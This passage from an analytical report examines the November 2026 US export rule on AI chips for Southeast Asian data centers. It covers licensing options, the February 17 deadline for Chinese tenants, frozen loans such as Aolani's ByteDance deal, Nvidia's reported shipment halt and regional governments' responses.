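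To get BIS's view of its counting method, a company can request an advisory opinion, which BIS is supposed to issue within 30 days, though the 2009 letter on cloud computing took about three months. A company could instead explain its method in the license application, where the officials reviewing the sale would have to consider it. This saves a step, but a mistake in the method could delay a real order.

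Companies can also submit comments on the rule until January 19. Comments might improve a later version, but they don't help with servers already in warehouses.

BIS may be harder to reach than it used to be. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies ten days before the rule took effect, described the Commerce Department as emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. Companies trying to interpret the new rule have more reason to fear a mistake and fewer chances to ask questions first, so it is reasonable for them to hold shipments until the answers are clearer.

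### One license for several shipments

A server maker could apply for one license to cover all the servers that a Malaysian provider plans to install, then deliver them in batches. A license authorizes the items, uses and parties in the application, and the January rule refers to "every shipment" of the goods described in one application.

Applying early works best for a provider with stable plans. Under the general rules, the license holder can make certain listed minor changes without asking BIS, such as lowering the price or using a different intermediary in the destination country. Any other change requires a replacement license. Adding another end user or switching to a different chip would probably require one, so a provider that hasn't decided between Blackwell and Rubin may gain little by applying early.

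A license holder can generally change the purchaser's or ultimate consignee's address without a replacement license if the new address is in the same country. This hardly matters for most goods, but it fits badly with the purpose of the November rule, because BIS might approve one building after checking its power supply and security, and the AI servers might then go to another. BIS could prevent this by making the approved site a condition of the license. An applicant that proposed this condition itself would give BIS one less reason for doubt.

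A large application is also riskier because officials who object to one tenant may hold up all the servers, including those for other customers. A server maker with an urgent order might do better to apply first for a smaller batch whose users are easy to explain, unless officials would have the same objection to the data center as a whole.

### Approving a data center in advance

BIS created another route in October 2024, when its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened an existing program for trusted foreign buyers to data centers. BIS examines the operator once, and suppliers can then send it approved items without applying for a license each time. The operator can apply to BIS itself, whereas under ordinary licensing it usually has to wait for its supplier to apply.

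Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers and safeguards, and that the host country would have to assure Washington that the technology would be secure. In the August 2026 version of the criteria, BIS also required a credible security plan or a record of running secure sites, respect for human rights, and that the operator's parent companies and subsidiaries have no ties to military or military-intelligence users. The EAR lists approved operators by name and location, according to *Export License Exception Expanded*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

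Part 750 gives BIS 30 days to resolve a request, which looks optimistic for an application that depends on a foreign government's assurance. A Malaysian provider that needs servers this winter would still be wise to have its supplier apply for an ordinary license.

It should also confirm that the data center program is still open before preparing a request. The program is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so repealing that rule does not necessarily end it. But BIS revised the program in that rule, and the criteria in force in August 2026 still referred to a list of countries from it. The November rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule's changes and amends the part of the EAR that contains the criteria. Depending on those amendments, BIS may have restored the 2024 version, kept some later changes or closed the program to new data centers.

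If the program remains open, it would best suit an operator with a long record, few or no Chinese tenants and a government willing to vouch for it. A provider like Aolani would have to disclose its plans with ByteDance at the start. It would also be asking BIS to trust it with many future shipments before BIS had approved the first one.

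## Dealing with existing Chinese customers before the 90-day deadline

Some data centers already had large Chinese tenants when the November rule came out. According to Morrison Foerster, § 744.24(b)(3) of the EAR requires a data center that was already supplying restricted-country companies above the 12 million TPP threshold before publication to obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, 2026 to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". The deadline is February 17, 2027.

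### Who gets the 90 days

Several press accounts overstated how many companies the 90-day window covered. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the whole rule "takes effect in 90 days", although it took effect three days after the article appeared. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) described the window as open to any data center above the threshold.

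The window covers only services that were already running. A Malaysian cloud provider that was renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company on November 18 has until February 17. If the provider had signed the customer but was still waiting for the servers, the service was not yet running, so its supplier needs a license before shipping them. A provider that would first cross the threshold in December needs a license before doing so. A provider that qualifies for the 90 days still needs a license to bring in new servers during that time.

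The provider also has to obtain the license by the February 17 deadline, so applying by then may not be enough. The government's review can take 90 days if a dispute reaches the President, which is as long as the whole window. An undisputed application can take 39 days, so BIS would need to register it by about January 9. A provider whose application is still pending on February 17 would want written confirmation from BIS that it may continue service.

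It isn't always clear who should apply for a license. In the introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security puts the duty on "any data center", but one company may own the building while several cloud providers own the servers inside. Suppose two providers in the same building in Johor each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies. Each supplies 6.3 million TPP, but the building supplies 12.7 million, and the providers may not know about each other's tenants. Cloud providers are hurrying to get licenses while the operators that host them try to clarify the requirements, according to the Reuters report *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (AsiaOne, 2026).

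The penalty is also vague. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS threatens foreign companies involved in evasion with temporary export bans or a place on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Either would stop a cloud provider from buying more chips, and probably spare parts. The threat is most serious for providers that plan to grow. A provider whose data center is full and whose customer has signed a long contract has less to lose, at least until its servers need replacing.

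BIS may have chosen this penalty because a license normally authorizes an export, reexport or transfer. It isn't clear that a provider does any of these when it keeps renting the same machines to the same tenant, but it will probably want to import more hardware later.

Shipments to Southeast Asia may not resume when the February 17 deadline passes, because the country license requirement has no end date. A server that needs a license to enter Malaysia on February 16 will still need one on February 18. The deadline could even reduce shipments if BIS restricts sales to providers that miss it.

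### Whether the older rentals were legal

A provider that applies has to tell BIS about its Chinese tenants, and BIS may think some of the chips serving them already needed a license.

The dispute goes back to guidance that BIS issued on May 31, 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies into a new section of the EAR, as part of its worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the new scheme, exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement had also lapsed. BIS replied that the requirement still applied to those companies' operations outside China.

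The guidance also did not require "bona fide" data center operators that otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips, "until further notice from BIS". The EAR forbid anyone to use, store, service or finance an item while knowing that an earlier export of it broke the rules, so a data center that discovered its chips had arrived without a required license could otherwise break the law by continuing to run them.

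But the guidance did not say that earlier shipments were legal, and it directed companies to the procedure for voluntarily reporting violations. The November deadline arguably removes some of the reassurance for operators with large Chinese tenants.

Morrison Foerster says the November rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS's documents contain arguments for both sides.

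In the rule's introduction, BIS calls the data center license requirement "a logical extension of existing controls" and says a license is already required to ship advanced chips "for" restricted-country companies. If a Malaysian provider bought servers to serve one Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that they were "for" that tenant all along. The May guidance is ambiguous on this point because it sometimes refers to exports "to" these companies and sometimes to items "for" them.

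A provider could respond by citing the 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS treated computing power as a service. It could also point out that BIS calls the November restrictions "new controls". If the 2023 requirement had already covered remote rental, BIS would have had little need for a new one.

The provider's argument seems stronger for ordinary rentals, in which a cloud company buys chips for its own business and then looks for customers. It is weaker if the Chinese tenant chose the hardware, paid in advance and had sole use of it for most of its working life, because the provider then looks more like a buyer acting on the tenant's behalf.

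This uncertainty could discourage providers from filing the applications BIS wants. A provider might fear that honestly describing its past rentals will start an investigation, and it would need legal advice on whether to report anything voluntarily before it files. BIS could reduce this fear by promising not to penalize providers for ordinary rentals they disclose in an application before the deadline.

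### What a cloud provider can do

Suppose a Malaysian provider has 5,000 H100s and was already renting 2,000 of them to a Chinese company when the rule came out. Those 2,000 chips supply the company with 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold. The provider has five main choices and could combine some of them.

**Applying for a license** is the only choice that could let the tenant keep all 2,000 chips for any purpose. The provider would have to disclose a lot about its business without knowing whether BIS will approve the application or what conditions it will set. Keeping its ownership secret would also hurt the provider because, according to Faisal, the rule presumes that an exporter knows of a prohibited use when a foreign data center will not or cannot disclose who owns it.

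The provider could **cut the tenant's use below the threshold** by leaving it with 757 chips and finding other customers for the remaining 1,243. This would satisfy the data center license requirement, but the provider might still struggle to buy more chips. According to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), CNBC reported that sellers of Nvidia chips had told cloud providers they would not supply them if *any* capacity went to Chinese companies.

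This is much stricter than Nvidia's reported policy earlier in the month. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) described an instruction to cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. If every chip earned the same, the Malaysian provider would have met that condition, with 60 percent of its revenue from outside China, while exceeding the legal threshold. If Chinese customers rented 757 of its chips, it would be under the threshold, but the sellers in CNBC's report would still turn it away.

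The provider could move the Chinese tenant to its own data center, with no link to the others. That site would still need a license for 2,000 chips, but the tenant would no longer complicate orders for the provider's other customers. The provider could also divide the tenant's chips among three unconnected sites, which would bring each below the threshold. It would have to pay for more staff and spare capacity, and BIS might treat a split made only to avoid the threshold as evasion.

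The chip research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may move their training to China and keep running models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If they do, demand could grow for small, separate sites, which are less suitable for training.

**A provider could rely on the recommender exemption**, which would let the tenant keep its chips if it used them only to recommend products, videos or posts. In the rule's introduction, BIS mentions the exemption right after the 90-day deadline, which suggests that a data center used only for this purpose would not need a license by February 17. Morrison Foerster treats the interaction between the two provisions as a separate issue, so a provider would be wise to check with BIS. It would also need to pay for enough monitoring to show that the tenant wasn't training language models.

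**Ending the contract** removes the problem most completely, but it can be very expensive. Manoj Purush, managing partner of the law firm Reed Smith's Singapore office, told Reuters that the cost could go beyond any exit fee. The operator could lose a major customer and still have to pay for reserved power, construction and loan interest. Staying in the contract also has legal risks. In mid-November, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

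Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, shows that replacing a risky customer is possible. It used to sell capacity at a Malaysian site to Megaspeed, but earlier in 2026 it replaced Megaspeed with another cloud provider, Zenlayer, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). It did this before many other data centers had reason to look for new tenants at the same time.

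Many providers may do best to apply for a license early and, if BIS has not approved it by February 17, cut the tenant's use below the threshold. This keeps the customer for as long as possible, but the provider needs a contract that lets it reduce the service at short notice. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) argues that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. A large Chinese tenant would often find the reduced service too small to be worth keeping.

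### Lenders want to see a license

Cloud providers usually borrow to buy chips, so lenders can stop a project that BIS might have approved. Banks have reason to be cautious because the EAR bans financing known violations and because a borrower could lose its main tenant.

Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase acted before most others by adding terms to a potential loan for Bridge that could grow to $6.6 billion. The terms make the borrower responsible for following US export controls and could let the banks declare a default after a breach. Dina reported on November 18 that about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders had told Bloomberg that their firms had not changed their terms and that US banks faced the greater risk.

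Within a week, Standard Chartered and Singapore's major banks had joined Citigroup in reviewing their data center clients, according to Faisal's account of a Bloomberg report from November 25. Some lenders had delayed joining the Bridge loan. One bank had decided against a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data center serves the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Bloomberg put the four affected loans at $7.8 billion in total but did not report that any had been canceled.

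Banks also found it harder to sell the risk on existing loans, according to *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The Singapore bank DBS was working on a risk transfer of about $1 billion, which slowed after the news. A private credit fund withdrew from a $300 million loan for a data center in Thailand. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, paused its plan to list shares in the United States.

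Zankore, an Indonesian cloud provider that Nvidia is helping to develop, signed a loan facility of up to $3.1 billion in September but had not drawn any of the money by early December, AsiaOne reported. Lenders were asking whether the chips could legally enter Indonesia and provide remote computing there, and what would happen if the US delayed, denied or withdrew a license. Zankore's suppliers would need a license for Indonesia even if Zankore had no Chinese tenant.

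PaleBlueDot, a California cloud company, is seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea to serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. South Korea is not one of the five countries, but having Xiaohongshu as a tenant could still trigger the data center license requirement. The recommender exemption might help if Xiaohongshu would use the site only to choose posts for its users.

According to Faisal, the law firm Katten told clients that the main risk was the mix of customers rather than the location. This fits PaleBlueDot, but Zankore's lenders also have to worry about location.

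Purush said that lenders may require proof of a US license before a borrower can draw money to buy chips. This protects the lender, but it could leave a small cloud provider paying for a building, power and lawyers while it waits. A lender could help by signing the loan now and releasing the money only once the license is granted, so that the provider can show BIS and its supplier that the project is real. But two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that lenders may lean towards canceling a signed but undrawn loan if the borrower fails to get a license.

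Nvidia has offered to guarantee some customers' loans, support the resale value of their chips and rent computing power itself. These measures could reduce a bank's losses if a tenant left, but they would not make an unlicensed shipment legal.

The total damage is hard to estimate. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, but this may overlap with the loans above. Natixis, a French bank, puts syndicated loans for Southeast Asian data centers at $48 billion since 2023. Only $3.6 billion of that, or 7.5 percent, was for projects with Chinese owners and tenants, to which Chinese and Southeast Asian banks are relatively highly exposed. This suggests that most existing loans are less exposed than one would think from the headlines, although the country license requirement could still stop many of these borrowers from expanding.

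Bankers in Singapore warned that loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia could slow for six to twelve months, well beyond the February deadline. Analysts at the credit rating agency S&P wrote that operators and lenders would probably stay cautious even if the government reversed the rule at once.

### Aolani and ByteDance

When BIS released the rule, Aolani had recently begun inviting banks to join a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a data center in Malaysia that ByteDance would use remotely. Bankers froze work on the loan within two days, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). Bankers at five lenders had discussed pulling out or not joining because they feared violating the new restrictions. DBS, which was arranging the loan, declined to comment. Aolani said it was working with regulators and its financing partners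 so that the project could go ahead "in full compliance with the new ruling".

The 90-day window does not help with this loan because Aolani had not yet bought the chips, and the new servers need a license before they ship. If Aolani was already supplying ByteDance above the threshold from other machines, it has until February 17 to get a license for that service.

The project is likely to far exceed the threshold. As a rough estimate, if Aolani spent the whole loan on B200s at $100,000 per chip, a deliberately high price that includes the rest of the server, it would get 4,800 chips with a total of 172.8 million TPP, more than 14 times the limit. The table applies the five choices to this hypothetical order.

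| Choice | What it would mean for the Malaysian project | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | The server maker asks BIS to approve both the destination and ByteDance's use | Delay and possible denial |
| Cut ByteDance's share | ByteDance gets at most 333 of the 4,800 chips | Aolani has to find tenants for the other 4,467 |
| Separate the sites | ByteDance's chips go to at least 15 unconnected data centers | Many more buildings, and poor conditions for training |
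| Use the recommender exemption | ByteDance uses the chips only for recommendations | Close monitoring of ByteDance's work |
| End the contract | Aolani looks for tenants from other countries | Loss of the customer the loan was meant to serve |

Aolani's supplier needs a license to send the servers to Malaysia, whichever of these options Aolani chooses. Ending the contract would make the license application easier to defend, but the banks would then have to judge whether Aolani could repay $480 million without ByteDance.

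The recommender exemption looks more promising for ByteDance than for most Chinese tenants because recommendations are central to TikTok, but it does not help if ByteDance wants the chips for training language models.

The frozen loan may also protect Aolani. If ByteDance gave up on the project now, Aolani would lose a large customer and whatever it had already spent on the site. If ByteDance left after Aolani had borrowed the money and bought the chips, Aolani would owe interest on the loan with no customer for thousands of machines, and it would need another license to sell them to a Malaysian company.

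## Holding, redirecting or releasing the orders

BIS could take months to rule on an application for a project like Aolani's, but Nvidia and the server makers had to decide immediately what to do with servers already on order. They could stop all shipments to the affected countries, ship only to American buyers, send the machines elsewhere, or store them until licenses arrived. The reported halt looks like the first option, although a company can stop all shipments first and then release or redirect orders as it reviews them.

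### The cost of a wrong shipment

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal shipment, or roughly $375,000 if that is more. It generally doesn't have to show that the company meant to break the law. This makes mistakes about the country license requirement especially risky, because that requirement applies regardless of what the shipper knows about the customer's tenants. Willful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which would probably hurt Dell or Supermicro much more than a fine.

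The case of Seagate, a hard drive maker, is a good argument for a server maker to stop shipping first if it is unsure how the November rule applies. In 2020, BIS extended its controls to more foreign-made goods going to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Seagate's two competitors stopped selling drives to Huawei, but Seagate decided that the rule didn't cover its products and kept selling. In 2023, it agreed to pay $300 million over about $1.1 billion of those sales.

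### Billed in Singapore, installed elsewhere

The country license requirement depends on where the goods go, not where the invoice is sent. Goods that only pass through a country on the way to a known destination count as exports to that destination, so a container that changes ships in Singapore on its way to Japan is an export to Japan. But if a distributor brings servers into its Singapore warehouse before it has a buyer, Singapore is the destination.

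Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's global revenue, but companies there used only 1 percent of the chips. Most of the rest never entered the country. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong expected the rule to have some effect on this trade and thought Singapore could manage it. He was more concerned about the chips that companies and data centers in Singapore use.

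A halt based on billing addresses would stop many orders that need no license and miss some that do. The press accounts mention both shipments to the four countries and buyers in them, so it isn't clear whether Nvidia went by the shipment's destination or the buyer's location.

### How much revenue is at stake

Nvidia booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, close to half of the roughly $216 billion the whole company earned in its fiscal year ending in January 2026. The Singapore figure is a poor measure of what the halt could cost. If 1 percent of Nvidia's sales by value stayed in Singapore, those sales would be worth about $2 billion a year.

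Malaysia is a much larger market for installed servers. Its investment agency approved 86 data center and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion, or about $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). But companies will spread that spending over several years, and much of it will go on land, buildings and power equipment. The annual sales at risk across the four countries are probably well above $2 billion and far below $104 billion, but these figures don't narrow the range much.

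Some of those sales might never have happened. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rule. He said operators sometimes reserve much more electricity than they need, to lock in the price, and set half of it aside for Chinese clients they expect to win later. The estimate comes from one anonymous source, but it is a reason not to calculate Nvidia orders directly from announced megawatts.

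The Chinese share of the market is also uncertain. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts China-linked capacity at 32 to 63 percent of the region's total. At the low end, most of the region's data centers could keep their tenants and would need licenses only because of their location, while at the high end a majority might also have to defend or replace their tenants.

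Losing a region's sales would hurt Supermicro more than Dell, relative to their size. Dell shipped about $25 billion of AI servers worldwide in its fiscal year ending in January 2026, less than a quarter of its revenue. Supermicro sells little besides servers and storage, and AI systems make up most of its sales.

### Stopping everything

A complete stop is easy to carry out because a sales department can search its orders by country in an afternoon. This mattered because the companies had only three days to prepare.

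Nvidia also had political reasons to be careful, because an unlicensed shipment to Johor would have been especially damaging if it had come to light during a week of congressional hearings. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026), an article produced with AI tools, reports that after his return Huang was due to appear before three House committees behind closed doors on December 1 and at a public Senate hearing on December 3. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was due to appear before the House committees in between.

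The main drawback of a complete stop is that it also blocks lawful sales. It's unclear whether the halt covered American companies with data centers in the four countries. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* mentions the exemption for American cloud companies when it describes the rule, but not when it describes the halt. The Reuters and Inquisitr accounts don't settle the question either. Nvidia may have stopped American companies' orders too while it set up the required reports, or it may have let them through without anyone mentioning it to the Financial Times.

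It is also unclear exactly when deliveries stopped. On November 24, two days before the Financial Times report, Thailand Business News' *Southeast Asia’s AI Data Centre Boom Faces Nvidia Supply Disruptions* (2026) described disruption to server shipments. This is weak evidence that the disruption began within days of the rule.

Another possible trigger was the Commerce Department's decision on November 23 to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Inquisitr reported that it was not known whether the halt was connected to this decision. The blacklisting alone would be an odd reason to stop shipments to four countries, since a supplier could refuse to sell to just the seven companies. None of them is listed under Indonesia, which the halt also covers. The country license requirement better fits the reported set of countries, although it does not explain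 why Brazil was included.

### Shipping only to American buyers

Releasing the American orders would recover some revenue without waiting for BIS, because US-headquartered companies are excluded from the country license requirement. These orders could be large. Google alone has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

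The server maker would still have to file the reports, trace the buyer's ultimate parent and check for large Chinese tenants. This is probably much easier when the buyer is Google than when it is a young cloud company with an office in California and investors in several countries. A server maker could start with a short list of well-known American buyers and add others as it finishes checking them.

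The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand, where other operators face tighter controls. If only American companies can get new Nvidia servers this winter, Thai and Malaysian customers who need those servers will have to rent from them, and some may not return to local providers. Local providers can't avoid the problem by buying AMD's most advanced chips, which are subject to the same license requirement.

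### Sending the machines elsewhere

Nvidia can redirect a chip much more easily before its server partners build it into a server. A chip meant for a Johor order can go into a server for Texas or Japan instead. The Malaysian customer then loses its place in the queue, but Nvidia loses little or nothing if demand in the new market exceeds supply.

Finished machines are harder to redirect because the new buyer must have a building ready with enough power and liquid cooling. The buyer may also want different storage or networking, in which case the server maker would have to change the machines and test them again.

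The original customer could instead take delivery in a country outside the five on the list, but the Commerce Secretary can add others. If many orders suddenly moved from Malaysia to one neighbor, that neighbor would be an obvious candidate to add. A server maker that redirects orders should expect BIS to ask why the new site needs so many chips.

Malaysian law also restricts moving servers that are already in the country. Since July 2025, anyone who exports American AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through it, has needed a Malaysian permit and has had to notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand. Sending a rack from a Penang warehouse to Japan could therefore take a month even if the United States required no license. The permit does not cover bringing new chips into Malaysia for use there.

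### Keeping the machines in storage

A customer that is likely to get a license may prefer that its supplier hold the servers, because the customer then keeps its place in the queue and can install them as soon as BIS grants the license. Meanwhile, the supplier can inspect the site and check the tenants.

Suppose a server maker stores $100 million of finished servers for 90 days. At 8 percent annual interest, financing them costs about $2 million. If the servers lose a quarter of their value each year as newer chips come out, the wait costs roughly another $6 million. The maximum civil fine for shipping them illegally would be $200 million. If the company is honestly unsure whether it needs a license, shipping at once would save money on average only if the chance of the maximum fine were below about 4 percent. The company could also lose its right to export, so storing the servers is much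 safer.

Holding an order is still expensive for a server maker. Supermicro's gross margin was below 10 percent in the second half of 2025, so a cost of $8 million could use up most or all of what it earned on the order. Nvidia's gross margin was above 70 percent. Nvidia can therefore afford to wait, while the server makers have a strong reason to press for an early release or ask the customer to pay for storage.

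The best approach is probably to hold all orders for a few days, release those from well-known American buyers once the reports are ready, and then divide the rest between storage and resale. Storing the machines makes sense if the buyer is a local provider with few Chinese tenants and a complete license application. If a provider won't disclose its owners, or its bank has frozen its loan, the supplier would do better to sell the machines to someone else.

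### What the governments have done

The governments have a stake in these choices because BIS has threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and other measures. BIS does not define "tolerate" in its public summary of the rule. A government could refuse to enforce American law, as Singapore does, and still act against companies that lie to suppliers.

Singapore has offered the most direct help. On November 17, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, Tham reports. Lawrence Wong said the same day that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there. A week later, he described work on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement", according to *S’pore working with US on chip export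 enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). American inspectors in Singapore could supply some of the evidence BIS wants before approving a license.

Singapore's government had not confirmed the reported halt in Nvidia shipments when Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong spoke on November 27. He said Singapore was reviewing its regulations and monitoring, and was working with Washington to keep Singaporean companies supplied with high-end chips, according to *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (Lim, 2026). But he said Singapore lacked information about what companies did abroad and needed other countries to provide evidence.

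Malaysia told its data centers to comply with the rule. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said it would give investors "clear direction", but he also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they affect data centers that serve third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the ministry was in contact with the US Embassy and trade representatives, and planned to inform all 117 approved data center projects once it had official details.

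Johari said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal reexports by data center tenants, and asked to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone. The next day, his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a review under Malaysian law of whether companies had reexported chips brought into or through the country (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). After the Megaspeed blacklisting, the ministry instructed the investment agency to tell data centers not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies.

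These steps deal with smuggling and blacklisted companies, but they don't show BIS how much computing power a Johor data center rents to ordinary Chinese tenants. Before the rule came out, Malaysia was considering a law that could help. It would let the government monitor data centers, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The law is still under consideration, so an application filed this winter can't rely on it.

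On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips produced in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He said Malaysia would not accept a condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, and that he had put this position to President Trump in Manila. Anwar's acceptance does not release any held orders, because the condition applies to chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the country license requirement covers chips entering or changing hands in Malaysia. If the condition covered Nvidia servers assembled in Malaysia by American companies, it could even prevent a server maker from redirecting them to Japan.

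Thai officials have played down the rule. The finance ministry expected companies to wait somewhat longer for AI chips but saw no cause for panic, and thought the rule could help bring order to the country's data center industry, according to the Thai news site Post Today (2026). Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reports that the central bank also forecast a limited impact, subject to conditions. Both statements came before the Financial Times reported the halt, so they may now seem too optimistic.

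In Indonesia, the clearest evidence is Zankore's undrawn loan. The Indonesian government has a strong interest in getting Zankore's chips licensed, but it can't issue the American license.

### Three earlier license disputes

Nvidia has waited for American licenses before, with very different results.

| Chips and destination | Start | First movement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 to China | Washington imposed a license requirement on April 9, 2025 | BIS began issuing licenses in August 2025, about four months later | About $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter ending in October |
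| Advanced chips to the Gulf | Washington extended its license requirement to some Middle Eastern customers in August 2023 | Microsoft received licenses for the United Arab Emirates before large local buyers did | Washington approved large sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, about 27 months after the start |
| H200 to China | President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that he would allow sales | Washington had approved small amounts by late February 2026 | Nvidia had earned no revenue from them by then, and later said it had stopped selling AI chips to China |

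Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within earlier export limits. When the US began requiring a license to export the chip, Nvidia had few other buyers for it and took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments. The Blackwell servers on hold for Malaysia are standard products that customers want in many countries, so a wait of the same length should cost Nvidia much less.

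The H20 and H200 cases also show that a license doesn't guarantee a sale. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 even after Washington allowed it, and Chinese customs obstructed the H200. Southeast Asian governments want the chips, so they are unlikely to obstruct sales in the same way. But a sale to a Malaysian provider could still fall through if the provider loses its bank or its main tenant before the license arrives.

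The closest comparison is the Gulf, where US officials also worried that third countries would pass chips or computing power to China, and where American cloud companies won approval more easily than local ones. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, received approval after large investment pledges and months of negotiations between governments. Malaysian and Thai companies may find it hard to offer as much.

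But 27 months is a poor forecast for Southeast Asia. Some licensed shipments reached the Gulf during that time, and the change of administration in January 2025 brought a new policy. The November rule also has an exclusion for American companies, which could let part of the trade restart in weeks. The Gulf case is better evidence of the order in which buyers might get chips than of how long they will wait.

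### Signs that shipments are resuming

As of December 5, 2026, there was no public report that the halted shipments had resumed. BIS keeps individual licenses confidential, so the first evidence will probably come from customers, lenders and trade data:

- **American deliveries.** An American cloud company receives new Nvidia servers in Malaysia or Thailand. This would suggest that suppliers are using the exclusion, but it would tell a local provider little about its own chances.
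- **Delivery dates.** Dell or Supermicro starts giving local customers firm dates again. A supplier that only takes deposits may still be waiting.
- **Loan drawdowns.** Zankore or another borrower draws money to buy chips. Lenders have been asking about licenses, so a drawdown would suggest that they had received a satisfactory answer.
- **Official agreements.** Singapore and the United States announce how "trusted access" will work, or BIS adds a Southeast Asian data center to its published list of approved operators.
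- **Company statements.** Nvidia or a server maker tells investors that it has received licenses for the region. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could also face questions about them at a Senate hearing due in mid-December.
- **Trade figures.** Taiwan, where manufacturers build many AI servers, publishes its export figures early in the following month. A rise in computer exports to Malaysia would be useful evidence if it lasted for several months.

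The December trade figures will be especially hard to interpret. They could include servers that were already in transit when the rule took effect, which the savings clause covers until December 19, as well as chips going to Malaysian factories and machines for American buyers. A local cloud provider installing servers that left the factory after November 19 would be much better evidence that the US is granting licenses.
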